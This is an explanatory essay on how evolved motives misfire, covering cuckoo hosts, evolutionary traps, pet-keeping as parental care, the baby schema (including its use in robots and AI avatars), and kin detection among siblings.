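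Another famous experiment has held up less well. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz moved a cardboard shape above young birds. It looked like a hawk when moved in one direction and like a goose when moved in the other, and Tinbergen reported that turkey chicks fled or crouched only when it looked like a hawk. When Wolfgang Schleidt repeated such tests in 1961, birds were afraid of any shape at first and gradually got used to it. Wild birds may therefore fear hawks more than geese simply because they see hawks less often. But later experiments found that inexperienced ducklings' heart rates varied more when they saw the hawk shape.

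Gull chicks peck at the red rod more than at a parent's bill, but nobody is sure why. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembles the bill as a chick crouching in the nest would see it from below. Ross-Smith tested this on lesser black-backed gull chicks from Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, and found little support for it. Chicks of several species whose adults have no red patch also show supernormal pecking responses. Chicks favoured food items that were red, thin or striped, as worms often are, which is some evidence that the rod appeals to them as food. But the response could also be a by-product of how their nervous systems work. If the rod does resemble a worm, chicks that peck at it are responding to it as food rather than as a parent, so the pecks alone don't show which motive the rod triggers.

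### Cuckoos and other exploiters

Once a cue reliably triggers a response, other organisms can profit by supplying it, as hover flies do with their wasp-like stripes. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* (2015) reports that young rockfish went aggressively for the fluorescent lures of a hydromedusa, a relative of the jellyfish.

The common cuckoo exploits parental care. A female lays her egg in the nest of another species, and the young cuckoo throws out the host's eggs and chicks after it hatches. *A review of the cues used for rejecting foreign eggs* (2022) lists host defences at every stage. Hosts may drive off adult cuckoos, throw out strange eggs or abandon the nest.

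Throwing out an egg is risky, because it might be the host's own. Hosts can lose heavily by rejecting their own eggs or by accepting a cuckoo's, according to *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts* (2025). Suppose that rejecting a cuckoo's egg saves four of the host's own, while a mistaken rejection loses one. In the formula above, B is 4 and C is 1, so a host should reject an egg only if the chance that it is a cuckoo's is above 20%. Most nests have no cuckoo's egg in them. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that common cuckoos had parasitised only 0.87% of yellow-throated bunting nests over five breeding seasons. At that rate, an egg's odd appearance would have to be about 29 times as common in parasitised nests as in others before rejecting the egg would benefit the host on average.

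A cuckoo's egg that closely matches the host's own gives the host almost no evidence that it is foreign. Cuckoo eggs in common redstart nests match so well that, in *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution* (2016), the redstarts never ejected one laid during their own laying period. They deserted many of the nests that cuckoos had visited, but rarely those in which researchers had placed a cuckoo's egg. The main cue for desertion therefore seems to be the sight of a cuckoo at the nest.

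It is harder to explain why a bird that throws out an egg with slightly wrong markings may go on to feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself. Part of the reason may be that by the time the parents could reject the chick, it has usually destroyed their brood, so they would gain only the chance to nest again. If that chance is worth one chick on average, and mistakenly rejecting their own chick loses one, the threshold for rejection is 50% instead of 20%. Egg rejection also removes many cuckoos before they hatch, which weakens selection for a second defence.

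In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem suggested another reason why hosts raise cuckoo chicks. Many hosts seem to learn what their own eggs look like from their first clutch. This is fairly safe, because even a parasitised clutch has some of their own eggs in it. But a parasitised first brood may consist only of a cuckoo, and parents that learned what their chicks look like from that brood would reject their own chicks in later years. This can't fully explain the behaviour of every host species, because some do abandon cuckoo chicks.

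The chick may also provide supernormal cues. A single cuckoo's begging calls resemble those of an entire brood of reed warblers, which helps to explain why reed warblers bring it so much food. However, in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), researchers played recordings of cuckoo chicks at the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom parasitize. The parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less. Perhaps an exaggerated call works only if it exaggerates something the host already responds to.

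### Evolutionary traps

A motive can misfire even in the environment where it evolved, because it relies on cues, because one kind of error does more harm than another, or because parasites exploit it. Birds, for example, were raising cuckoos long before people put plaster eggs in nests. A supernormal stimulus must go beyond what an animal's ancestors usually met, but it can be natural, as a cuckoo chick is. The last cause, environmental change, involves novelty by definition.

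Biologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where a cue that used to guide animals to good choices leads them to harmful ones because their environment has changed too quickly for them to adapt. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with small glass bumps, and were much larger than any beetle. The males had presumably never needed a more precise way to recognize females, because nothing else in their habitat looked like them.

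A trap can make a useful response harmful without any change in the animal. The earlier response, with a B of 98 and a C of 2, gained 58 on average when 60% of its triggers were genuine. If false triggers increase until only 1% are genuine, the average becomes 0.01 × 98 − 0.99 × 2, a loss of 1. The animal would then do better to ignore the cue, but it may be unable to detect that the cue has become unreliable.

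If the share of genuine triggers in this example fell from 60% to 10%, nine in ten responses would be misfires, but the average response would still gain 8. A new environment can therefore cause many misfires without creating a trap, in which the motive does more harm than good.

The harm caused by a false alarm can also change. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon to find the water. On a dark beach, a hatchling that sets off in slightly the wrong direction may lose only a little time, but near a lit road it may crawl under a car.

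Animals sometimes escape from traps by learning, as the great tits near Cambridge learned to tell printed flies from printed wasps. Selection can also help if individuals differ in how easily false triggers attract them. Where bottles are common, a male beetle that can tell glass from a female should leave more offspring, but that ability takes many generations to spread, and people may change the bottles first.

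## Why do people care for pets as if they were children?

Many people feed, nurse and mourn animals that do no work for them. The psychologist John Archer described this evolutionary puzzle in *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (1997). Someone who becomes attached to a member of another species and spends resources on it should, in theory, leave fewer descendants than someone who doesn't. Kin selection can't explain the attachment, because a dog is effectively unrelated to its owner.

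Biologists classify close associations between species by whether both benefit, one benefits without harming the other, or one benefits and harms the other. Archer puts pets in the last group, as social parasites. Archer's shorter article, *Reigning cats and dogs* (1997), compares them with cuckoos and, more closely, with a small beetle that lives in ants' nests. The beetle imitates the touch and smell signals that control the ants' social behaviour, so the ants accept it and look after it. Archer thinks dogs and cats similarly supply the signals that trigger human parental care, though, like the beetle, they don't intend to manipulate anyone. Dogs and cats have reproduced far more successfully than their wild ancestors, while their owners have spent time and money that could have gone to children or other relatives.

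This account makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that love for a pet is a misfire of motives that evolved for human relationships, mainly those between parent and child. The second is that this love leaves owners with fewer descendants. A puppy can be outside the proper domain of parental care even if caring for it doesn't reduce the number of children its owner has.

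Archer thinks that an infant-like face attracts people at first, but that whether they go on caring depends on how the animal behaves. Dogs and cats show affection, play with objects and have moods that people can recognise. Owners make up for the lack of conversation by behaving as if the animal understood them, and in one American survey most owners talked to their pets. Some owners prefer their pets to people, apparently because pets don't judge them.

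### The baby schema

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz listed the features that he thought make people feel tender toward infants and want to look after them. These features, known as the baby schema, include a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, and short, thick limbs. The young of many mammals and birds have some of them too, so if these features are input conditions for parental care, many animals will meet those conditions. Lorenz relied on looking at examples and, as the 2024 review *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* points out, made no systematic measurements.

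Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, tested the idea by digitally altering photographs of 17 real babies to make two new versions of each face. One had a rounder face, a higher forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and the other had the opposite features. Sixty-two students rated how cute the 51 faces were, and 44 others rated how much each face made them want to take care of the baby. The more infantile versions scored highest on both ratings, and the less infantile ones scored lowest. Because the same babies appeared in all three versions, differences between babies, such as eye colour, can't explain the result. The researchers kept the altered features within the normal range for infants, so the faces were not supernormal stimuli.

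Women wanted to care for the more infantile faces more than the unaltered ones, whereas men wanted to care for both about equally. Only 25 women and 19 men answered this question, so the difference is not well established. The experiment also measured people's stated wish to give care rather than the care they would actually give. A brain-imaging study by Glocker (2009) found that the baby schema activates the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

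The students rated strangers' babies. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the response to the baby schema may have evolved to draw care from anyone in a group who could help, which fits Hrdy's account. But the students' ratings, like the hospital mix-ups, don't show which infants parental care evolved for.

People also respond to the schema in animal faces. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, altered pictures of humans, dogs and cats in a similar way and showed them to children aged three to six. More infantile features affected how cute the children found the faces and where they looked, for animals as well as humans. People therefore don't need to have been parents to respond this way.

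There is also some evidence from real decisions. Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, cites an animal shelter study in which dogs with more juvenile faces were more likely to be adopted. Archer adds that popular family breeds look and behave like young wolves in some respects, and *That brachycephalic look* examines the infant-like faces of short-muzzled breeds. Breeders who select for such faces produce a cultural domain of parental care, much as portrait painters produce one for face recognition. Dogs differ in this respect from Archer's beetle, which the ants did not breed for its traits.

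### A child, an adult, a dog and a puppy

People can also feel tender toward an animal they have only read about. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2005. Undergraduate women read a newspaper article about a volunteer helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, a 5-year-old dog or a 4-month-old puppy. The women then rated their sympathy and compassion for her on a scale from 1 to 7.

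Average sympathy was 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog, 4.84 for the puppy and 4.25 for the student, although the women rated the student as most like themselves. Batson concludes that sympathy for strangers comes from parental care, which people extend well beyond their own children, rather than from seeing oneself in others.

The puppy scored slightly lower than the adult dog, though Batson reports only the differences between the student and the other three as significant. If infant features were all that mattered, the puppy should have scored higher. Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017), in *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, found a similar pattern among 256 students, who felt less empathy for adult human victims than for children, puppies or grown dogs. The victim's age made a difference only for human victims.

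A likely reason is that dogs depend on people all their lives. A grown dog with a broken leg can't call a doctor or explain where it hurts. Helplessness may therefore be an input condition of parental care, alongside an infant's looks. But a parental motive isn't needed to explain these results. People might judge that a child or a dog needs help more than an adult does, and feel sorry for whoever needs it most.

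In a comment on Batson's essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal agreed that empathy probably began with parental care, but argued that its extension to unrelated adults still needs an explanation in terms of survival advantages. Batson replied that it is enough if selection did not act strongly against this extension. Batson seems to be right, at least about pets. If our ancestors only occasionally took in a young animal, there would have been little selection pressure to make them choosier.

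Brain imaging might show whether pets and children engage the same mechanism. For *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog* (2014), Stoeckel, Palley and colleagues scanned 14 women who each had a child aged two to ten and had owned a dog for at least two years. The women looked at photographs of their own child and dog and of an unfamiliar child and dog. Pictures of their own child and dog activated many of the same regions, including some involved in emotion, reward and recognising faces. Compared with a blank screen, pictures of their own child activated a part of the midbrain associated with reward and attachment, but pictures of their own dog did not.

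That last result is weaker than it sounds. When the researchers directly compared responses to the women's own children and their own dogs, midbrain activity did not differ significantly. The only region with relatively higher activity for the child was another part of the reward system, where activity fell less for the child than for the dog. The overlap is not strong evidence either, since regions such as the amygdala respond to many things that matter emotionally.

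None of the brain regions the researchers examined responded differently to a woman's own dog than to an unfamiliar one, although several responded differently to her own child than to an unfamiliar child. Thirteen of the 14 women considered their dog a member of the family. If tenderness and lasting attachment are separate mechanisms, dogs may trigger tenderness much as children do, but trigger attachment less strongly or in a different way. With so few participants, though, the scans could easily have missed a real difference.

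### Do owners benefit?

Caring for pets would be much less puzzling if owners benefited enough from it. Herzog reviews three ways it might have raised owners' reproductive success: by improving their health, by advertising that they would make good parents, or by giving them practice in looking after children.

The health benefits of owning pets are uncertain. A 1980 study found that heart attack patients who owned pets were more likely to be alive a year later, and other studies have linked pets to lower blood pressure and less loneliness. But several large surveys found more depression, anxiety or insomnia among owners, and Herzog found no evidence that owners live longer. Pets also injured people. Dogs bit about four and a half million Americans a year, and more than 85,000 a year seriously injured themselves by tripping over pets.

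The evidence for advertising includes an experiment in which a handsome man approached 240 women in a shopping mall and asked for their phone numbers. About 10% gave him one when he was alone and 30% when he had a dog with him. The dog made him more appealing or less alarming, but the experiment did not show that having a dog leads to having more children. The evidence for practice is that children with pets tend to be more empathetic, but empathetic children may also be more likely to ask for a pet.

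Archer tests all these proposals by asking whether pet owners have more surviving descendants than non-owners. Even if they do today, that would not show that selection favoured love for pets. Where dogs helped our ancestors by hunting or guarding the camp, people could have valued that work without treating the dogs as children.

### Pets and shared child care

The anthropologist Shelly Volsche traces pet care to alloparenting, or caring for young that are not one's own. Volsche's essay for The Conversation, republished in Scientific American as *Dog and Cat ‘Moms’ and ‘Dads’ Really Are Parenting Their Pets*, starts from Hrdy's view that early humans raised children cooperatively. Humans evolved to help with other people's children and might now nurture animals instead, especially if having children has become difficult or unappealing. A pet takes less time, money and emotional energy than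 a child.

Volsche (2021) surveyed 917 American dog and cat owners, of whom 620 were parents and 254 were not. The nonparents were more attached to their animals, did more of the general care and more often used words such as "parent" and "kids". The two groups reported similar amounts of training and play. Volsche recruited the owners through social media and 85% were women, so they may not be typical. The difference could also arise simply because parents have less time for a dog and often get one for their children's benefit.

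Volsche had earlier interviewed 28 pet owners who had chosen not to have children. Many called themselves a pet's "mom" only as shorthand, and they didn't treat their animals as small, furry humans. Some, for example, used puzzle feeders so that their pets could forage. Volsche concludes that these owners really are parenting, and that a pet is a trade-off against raising children but not a substitute for a child.

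On this account, selection favoured care for a wider range of children, but that doesn't bring dogs into the proper domain. Ancestors who minded a neighbour's baby could expect food or help in return from its parents, while a puppy's parents could offer neither. Volsche writes that humans may have evolved to nurture, rather than to parent, which is broad enough to seem to include dogs. But selection favoured nurturing only when it went to certain recipients, so the proper domain has to be narrower than everything people can nurture. Pet care would still be a misfire, though of a broader motive than the one Archer had in mind.

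If parental care resembles the urges of Tinbergen's captive birds, which accepted poor substitutes when they had no chance of a mate, people without children should be especially attached to their pets. Volsche's proposal implies much the same, so the survey can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts. A better test would be to check whether people who already do a lot of child care, such as grandparents, lose interest in pets.

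### Societies without pets

Herzog objects that neither adaptation nor misfiring parental care can explain why pet-keeping varies so much. The best evidence of this variation is Peter Gray and Sharon Young's study of anthropological records from 60 societies. People lived with dogs in 53 of them but regarded dogs as pets in only 22. They fed dogs adequately and let them indoors in seven societies, played with them in three, and regularly beat them in 13. The Kiembu of Kenya keep dogs to guard against animals and strangers, never let them into the house, and have no word for "pet".

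Attitudes also change much faster than genes can. Ordinary people in Britain and the United States have commonly kept pets for only about 200 years. Americans registered 2,526 Irish setter puppies in 1961 and 61,549 in 1974, but ten years later the number had fallen to 7% of its peak. Films featuring dogs produced similar surges. Herzog and colleagues found that people mostly copy one another's choice of breed, with little regard for how healthy or well behaved the dogs are. Pets that look nothing like babies can also become popular, as giant stag and rhinoceros beetles did in Japan in the 1960s.

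Irish setters' faces didn't change much between 1961 and 1974, so an evolved response to faces can't explain the breed's boom in popularity. Such a response may still help to explain why far more people live with dogs than with turtles. Herzog accepts that parental urges and infantile features make people ready to bond with some animals, but argues that they aren't enough to explain pet-keeping.

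Evidence from other species supports Herzog on this point. In homes and laboratories, animals can become attached to members of other species. In an early experiment, six of 18 kittens raised with rats became attached to them. Such attachments hardly ever form in the wild, although many mammals care for their young. Herzog found one possible exception, a group of capuchin monkeys in Brazil that adopted a baby marmoset. Two females took turns carrying and feeding it, but people were giving the monkeys food every day. Wild chimpanzees sometimes catch small animals and play with them, usually until the animals die. In one case, a female then carried a dead hyrax around for more than an hour and groomed it. Parental care that can misfire is evidently not enough to produce pet-keeping. Keepers also need spare food, some understanding of what the animal needs, and probably the approval of other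 people.

The misfire account does make a prediction about societies without pets, though. A Kiembu farmer who keeps dogs outside may still feel an urge to care for a newborn puppy, and local custom may stop the farmer from acting on it. If so, the actual domain of parental care is similar everywhere and culture decides what people do about it. If people in such societies feel nothing, culture must shape the input conditions themselves, as experience changed what the great tits near Cambridge treated as a wasp. Settling this would take an experiment like Borgi and colleagues', done among the Kiembu, because both possibilities are consistent with how people there treat their dogs.

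Recent work on dogs as children also gives culture a large role. In *Redefining Parenting and Family*, Gillet and Kubinyi (2025) note that pet ownership is growing most in Western and East Asian cities, while birth rates are falling and networks of relatives are shrinking in many societies. Even there, most owners do not see their dog as their child. In a representative Hungarian survey cited in *My Little Son, My Everything*, 16% of owners did.

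### Do pets replace children?

If pets lower their owners' reproductive success, as Archer argued, one might expect more pets to mean fewer babies, and some figures seem to fit. In 2023, South Korea had the world's lowest fertility rate, 0.72 children per woman, and one of its shopping sites sold more dog strollers than baby strollers, according to Fortune's *Sales of dog strollers outpace baby strollers* (2024). The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams points out in *In Case You Missed It…* that Americans search Google for cats more often in states with lower birth rates, and that spending on pets in the United States has soared as births have fallen. He thinks both findings are to be expected if pets sometimes take the place of children.

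These patterns are also what we would expect if pets had no effect on births. Shops sell fewer baby strollers when fewer babies are born, regardless of what dog owners do. Higher incomes and later marriage could both reduce births and increase spending on pets. The people searching for cats in a state with few births may not be the ones without children.

Taiwanese records allow a much better test because they follow individuals. *Cats Dogs and Babies*, a working paper by Ming-Jen Lin and colleagues, links pet registrations to tax files for 23 million people. Households with dogs are more likely than others to have children, while households with cats are less likely to. People usually get their first pets in their twenties or early thirties, several years before the peak age for having children. PhillyVoice's *Getting a dog increases the likelihood of having a baby by 33%* (2025) describes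 the dog as a possible dress rehearsal for a baby, and The Star's *Trading cries for barks* (2026) reports that the researchers favour a similar explanation.

A couple who get a dog may already be settling down to have a family, so the 33% does not by itself show that dogs cause babies. Changes in the cost of having children provide more telling evidence. The researchers used a childbirth subsidy to see how pet ownership changed when having a child became cheaper, and lottery wins to see how it changed when people simply had more money. Pet ownership rose when children became cheaper. It should have fallen if pets were substitutes for children, just as people buy less margarine when butter gets cheaper. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Cats, dogs, and babies, in Taiwan* (2025), gives a cross elasticity of −1.32, meaning that a 1% fall in the effective cost of children goes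 with a rise of about 1.3% in pet ownership.

This counts against Archer's claim that keeping pets leaves owners with fewer descendants, at least in Taiwan and on average, but love for pets could still be a misfire. The baby schema can't explain why dogs and cats differ, since kittens also have big eyes and round heads. The difference more likely reflects who chooses each animal and how they live.

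Pets may also replace children for some people even if they don't on average. In *Pet attachment and its impact on family planning in Singapore*, some owners said their pets had made them more inclined to have children, while others said their pets had made them less inclined. Owners who have children may keep their pets but give them less attention. British parents in *A comparative study of diet choice and feeding management* (2026) remembered their pets as "our babies before we had our babies", but had less time and energy for them after their children were born, and many felt guilty about it.

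### Robots and AI companions

For *Isn't It Cute*, researchers altered pictures of car fronts to fit the baby schema, for instance by enlarging the headlights, and showed them to 57 people. The participants responded more positively to the baby-faced cars than to the originals, both in their ratings and in the activity of their facial muscles. This suggests that they liked the look of the altered cars more, but it doesn't show that they wanted to look after them.

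Social robots and virtual pets can prompt care through their behaviour as well as their looks. Paro, a Japanese robot used in care homes, resembles a baby seal and responds to stroking. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, was just a few dots on a screen, but it beeped when hungry and died if neglected, and many children took it everywhere. Its appeal fits the suggestion that signs of need can trigger care even with little resemblance to an infant's face.

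AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal relationships, often have no body, so Archer's account of how attachment to a pet lasts may apply to them better than the baby schema does. Dog owners have to imagine what the dog would say, while a chatbot answers in words, remembers details and rarely criticises. Loneliness may strengthen the attachment. In an experiment Herzog cites, people whom researchers had made to feel lonely were more inclined to attribute human qualities to their pets. Still, many users treat a companion as a friend or a lover, and those attachments presumably draw on motives other than parental care.

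Designers can give AI systems infant-like features. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026) extends the baby schema from faces to names and AI avatars, on the theory that all of them can bring infants to mind. As the title indicates, these cues influenced people's moral expectations of a decision-maker. Those expectations concern how the decision-maker will behave, so the finding doesn't show whether a baby-faced avatar makes people want to look after it.

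Care benefits pets but not present-day robots. A puppy is outside the proper domain of parental care, but feeding it keeps a hungry young animal alive, just as feeding a baby does. A Tamagotchi could not feel hunger, so pressing its button only stopped the beeping and made the child feel better.

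## How does kin altruism reach people who are not kin?

Unlike infants, siblings have no common look that identifies them. They often resemble each other, but so do many strangers. People therefore have to infer who their siblings are from circumstances such as growing up in the same home. An unrelated stepbrother who moves in at the age of two shares that upbringing almost as fully as a brother does.

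### The kinship index

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed a model of how people infer who their kin are. In the model, a psychological system combines cues into a separate kinship index for each familiar person, an internal estimate of how closely that person is related to oneself. The index can rise as more evidence comes in. A high index makes one more willing to help the person and makes the thought of sex with them repellent. Both effects would have benefited our ancestors. Helping siblings can spread shared genes, as Hamilton's rule explains, and avoiding sex with them prevents inbreeding, which raises children's risk of inheriting two copies of a harmful gene.

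The model has two main cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which the researchers call maternal perinatal association. A baby whom an ancestor's mother nursed day after day was very probably her own child. But only older siblings can use this cue, because younger ones weren't alive when their mother nursed the older ones. Younger siblings have to rely on the second cue, which is how many years they live with another child while parents are looking after them both.

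Lieberman and colleagues argue that children can't learn which cues to trust by checking them against actual relatedness, since relatedness is what they are trying to find out. Selection must therefore have built the cues into the system.

Suppose that nine in ten of the children our ancestors grew up with were full siblings and one in ten was unrelated. Their average relatedness to these children was then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If an act of help added 10 units to the recipient's reproductive success and took 4 from the helper's, the benefit weighted by relatedness (r × b) was 4.5, which is more than 4, so selection favoured helping. Over ten such acts, the helper gained a net 1 unit for each of the nine siblings and lost 4 on the unrelated child, a total gain of 5. But someone with the same disposition who grows up in a home with no relatives loses 4 units with every such act.

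### What siblings reported

To test the model, Lieberman and colleagues gave questionnaires to more than 600 people. In the part about altruism, 154 students answered questions about 287 siblings, including how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give each a kidney. Other participants rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were. Some involved incest between a brother and sister whom the participant didn't know.

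When participants lacked the maternal cue, as younger siblings do, those who had lived with a sibling longer were more altruistic toward that sibling, with a correlation of 0.41. When they had the cue, the correlation was only 0.05, because they were fairly altruistic however long they had lived together. Participants without the cue reached the same level of altruism after 14 to 18 years of living together.

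Sexual aversion followed the same pattern. Years together correlated with disgust and with moral disapproval of incest at between 0.24 and 0.38 among people without the maternal cue, and at zero or slightly below among people with it. This pattern is the best evidence for an index. If each cue affected altruism directly, years together should have made some difference to everyone. If altruism and aversion had nothing in common, there would be no reason for both to depend on the same cues in the same way.

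The researchers also checked whether people from stable homes are simply nicer. Years spent with a sibling did not predict how generous participants considered themselves in general. Disapproval of incest rose with years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex but not with one of the same sex, although the same-sex comparison included only 30 people.

Participants were more altruistic toward older step-siblings and adoptive siblings the longer they had lived with them, even though they knew that these siblings weren't blood relatives. Time lived together correlated with altruism at 0.38 and, among men, with sexual disgust at 0.47. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that cues of kinship override beliefs about it when the two conflict.

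That conclusion is too strong. The altruism result rests on 22 pairs of siblings and the disgust result on 16. With 22 pairs, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 0.7. Everyone in this comparison also believed the same thing about their sibling, so the result can't show whether that belief or living together matters more. It does suggest that the belief doesn't cancel the effect of living together.

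Among younger siblings as a whole, beliefs about relatedness predicted altruism better than years together did, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.12 after controlling for the other factor. Years together better predicted all three measures of sexual aversion. People may therefore rely on their beliefs about who is related to them when they decide whom to help, while their disgust depends more on how they grew up.

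### Unrelated children who grow up together

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood are later averse to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. The most famous evidence comes from Israel's communal settlements, the kibbutzim. Until the early 1980s, children of the same age on most kibbutzim ate, studied, bathed and slept together in a children's house. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same peer group. Luo (2011) points out in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* that in 12 of these couples, the partners had been in the same group only after the age of three.

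Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis in which fourteen marriages between peers was close to the number one would expect, given that young people on a kibbutz could also marry someone older or younger, someone from another kibbutz, or someone they met in the army. People also don't marry everyone who attracts them. Shor and a colleague had earlier interviewed 60 people who grew up in this system. More than half recalled a moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion. Most of those who felt attracted had not acted on it, often because they feared damaging the group.

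Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim about their present feelings toward peers. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with longer as children, as the model predicts, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with longer. Participants were also more altruistic toward peers they had lived with longer. This fits the model, but friendship from long acquaintance could also explain it. Sexual aversion is the better test because friendship doesn't normally produce it, and the kibbutz evidence for aversion is mixed.

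Respondents to the same survey rated how wrong various acts were, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76, and sex between two kibbutz classmates averaged 8.86. Yet kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings, and they probably saw little of their mother caring for a new baby, because babies lived in a children's house too. Shor takes this as a sign of how powerful the ordinary incest taboo is. At the least, knowing who one's siblings are seems to matter a great deal.

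In Taiwan, by contrast, social pressure pushed some people who had been raised together to marry. Some families adopted a young girl, raised her with their son and later had the two marry, an arrangement known as minor marriage. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children than couples in other arranged marriages. They had more children when the girl had been adopted at an older age, although age at adoption made much less difference after three.

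Minor marriages avoid one weakness of the kibbutz evidence, since the families wanted the couple to have sex. But Shor lists other reasons such marriages might fail. Families often treated the adopted girls harshly, neighbours looked down on the marriages, and the couple had grown up as brother and sister until shortly before the wedding. A girl adopted at six also had fewer years of harsh treatment than one adopted at birth, so harsh treatment could explain the link with age at adoption. A high kinship index should also make these couples unusually generous to each other, but birth records don't show whether they were.

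Researchers still disagree about whether the early years matter most. In the 2007 data, total years together generally predicted altruism and aversion better than the age at which living together began. Luo surveyed Chinese students whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. Among men without the maternal cue, those within three years of their sister's age were more averse to incest than those with a larger age gap, even when Luo adjusted for years together. Luo found no such difference among women or among men who had the maternal cue. The two groups of men without the cue had only 41 and 34 members, so the finding needs repeating.

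### Half-siblings and step-siblings

Families with half-siblings and step-siblings offer a more ordinary test, because relatives may live apart and non-relatives together without any unusual institution. In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (2016), Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues compared such siblings in six samples. Five were of students, two from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina. The sixth came from a village of about 600 people on the Caribbean island of Dominica, where kin groups own the land. The villagers said how willing they would be to give a sibling half of their payment for taking part, nurse the sibling through an illness, and serve some of the sibling's jail time.

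The 2007 pattern reappeared. Without the maternal cue, the correlation between years together and altruism was between 0.35 and 0.63 in five of the samples, including Dominica. It was only 0.19 in Argentina, where chance could explain it. With the maternal cue, years together did not reliably predict altruism in any sample. However, one Californian sample has exactly the same age range, average age and spread of ages as the students who answered the altruism questions in 2007, so it may consist largely of the same people. The other five samples are better evidence that the result can be repeated.

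The mechanism can also miss relatives. Half-siblings are equally related whether they share a mother or a father. But participants in the four American and Belgian samples were about as altruistic toward a younger maternal half-sibling as toward a younger full sibling, and no more altruistic toward a younger paternal half-sibling than toward a younger step-sibling. Nearly all had the maternal cue for their mother's children, and none had it for their father's children by another woman. Paternal half-siblings are in the proper domain of kin altruism, but they supply few of the cues that would place them in its actual domain.

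Sznycer and colleagues also tested a possible paternal cue, which was living with one's father and the new baby just after its birth. It made no detectable difference after they controlled for the maternal cue. They suggest that fatherhood was less certain than motherhood in ancestral families, which would have made the paternal cue less reliable. But very few participants had the paternal cue without the maternal one, so they could have missed a weak effect.

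Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) asked 196 people in Hungary how warm or quarrelsome their childhood relations with their siblings had been (*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*). More closely related siblings got on better only if they had lived apart and seldom met. Among siblings who had lived together, relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship.

The table of siblings who lived together lists only two step-siblings, too few to prove that children treat step-siblings as siblings once they share a home. The detailed analysis of such families left out the step-siblings and compared full siblings with maternal half-siblings. The kinship model predicts little difference between those two groups, since both usually grow up with the same mother in the same house.

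Gyuris and colleagues also describe a polygynous Mormon community in the United States, where children of one father but different mothers grew up in the same family. Although they shared a home and their religion taught them not to distinguish between full and half-siblings, as adults they felt closer to their full siblings, visited them more on family occasions and gave them more help. The maternal cue could explain this, and so could each mother's efforts to keep her own children close.

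Warm people might both stay at home for longer and help their siblings more, which could explain the link between years of living together and help. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch, in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, used population data from Finland to compare different siblings of the same person, so a person's general warmth could not produce the result. The maternal cue and years of living together were both still associated with more contact, greater emotional closeness and more help in adulthood. As in the other studies, years together mattered when the maternal cue was absent.

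### What else could explain the pattern?

All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody can ethically assign babies to households at random. Children who live together for longer also play together more, swap more favours and share more memories, so they may help each other later because they are friends. *Altruism among siblings vs. friends in a contemporary affluent population* (Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Dunbar, 2026), a Finnish survey of 1,254 adults, shows how much help friendship can produce. People were more likely to receive practical help from friends (58.3%) than from full siblings (45.1%). Siblings were more likely to help with childcare, which demands more of the helper, but 36.7% of people had still received childcare help from friends.

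Age gaps might explain why years together stop mattering when someone has the maternal cue, which friendship doesn't easily explain. For an older sister who has lived with her brother since he was born, the number of years they share before she turns 18 depends mostly on their age gap. Sznycer and colleagues found that people were more altruistic toward younger siblings when the gap was larger, perhaps because younger children need more help. Greater need could therefore cancel out the effect of fewer years together. In their main adjustment for age difference, the researchers assumed that a gap has the same effect on help for older and younger siblings, but their results suggest that it doesn't.

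A greater need for help can't explain sexual disgust, though, and disgust showed the same pattern in 2007. This makes disgust, the second output, very valuable to the theory, but the pattern has not always held. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years of living with a sibling of the same sex predicted disgust at incest, while years with a sibling of the other sex did not, roughly the reverse of the earlier finding.

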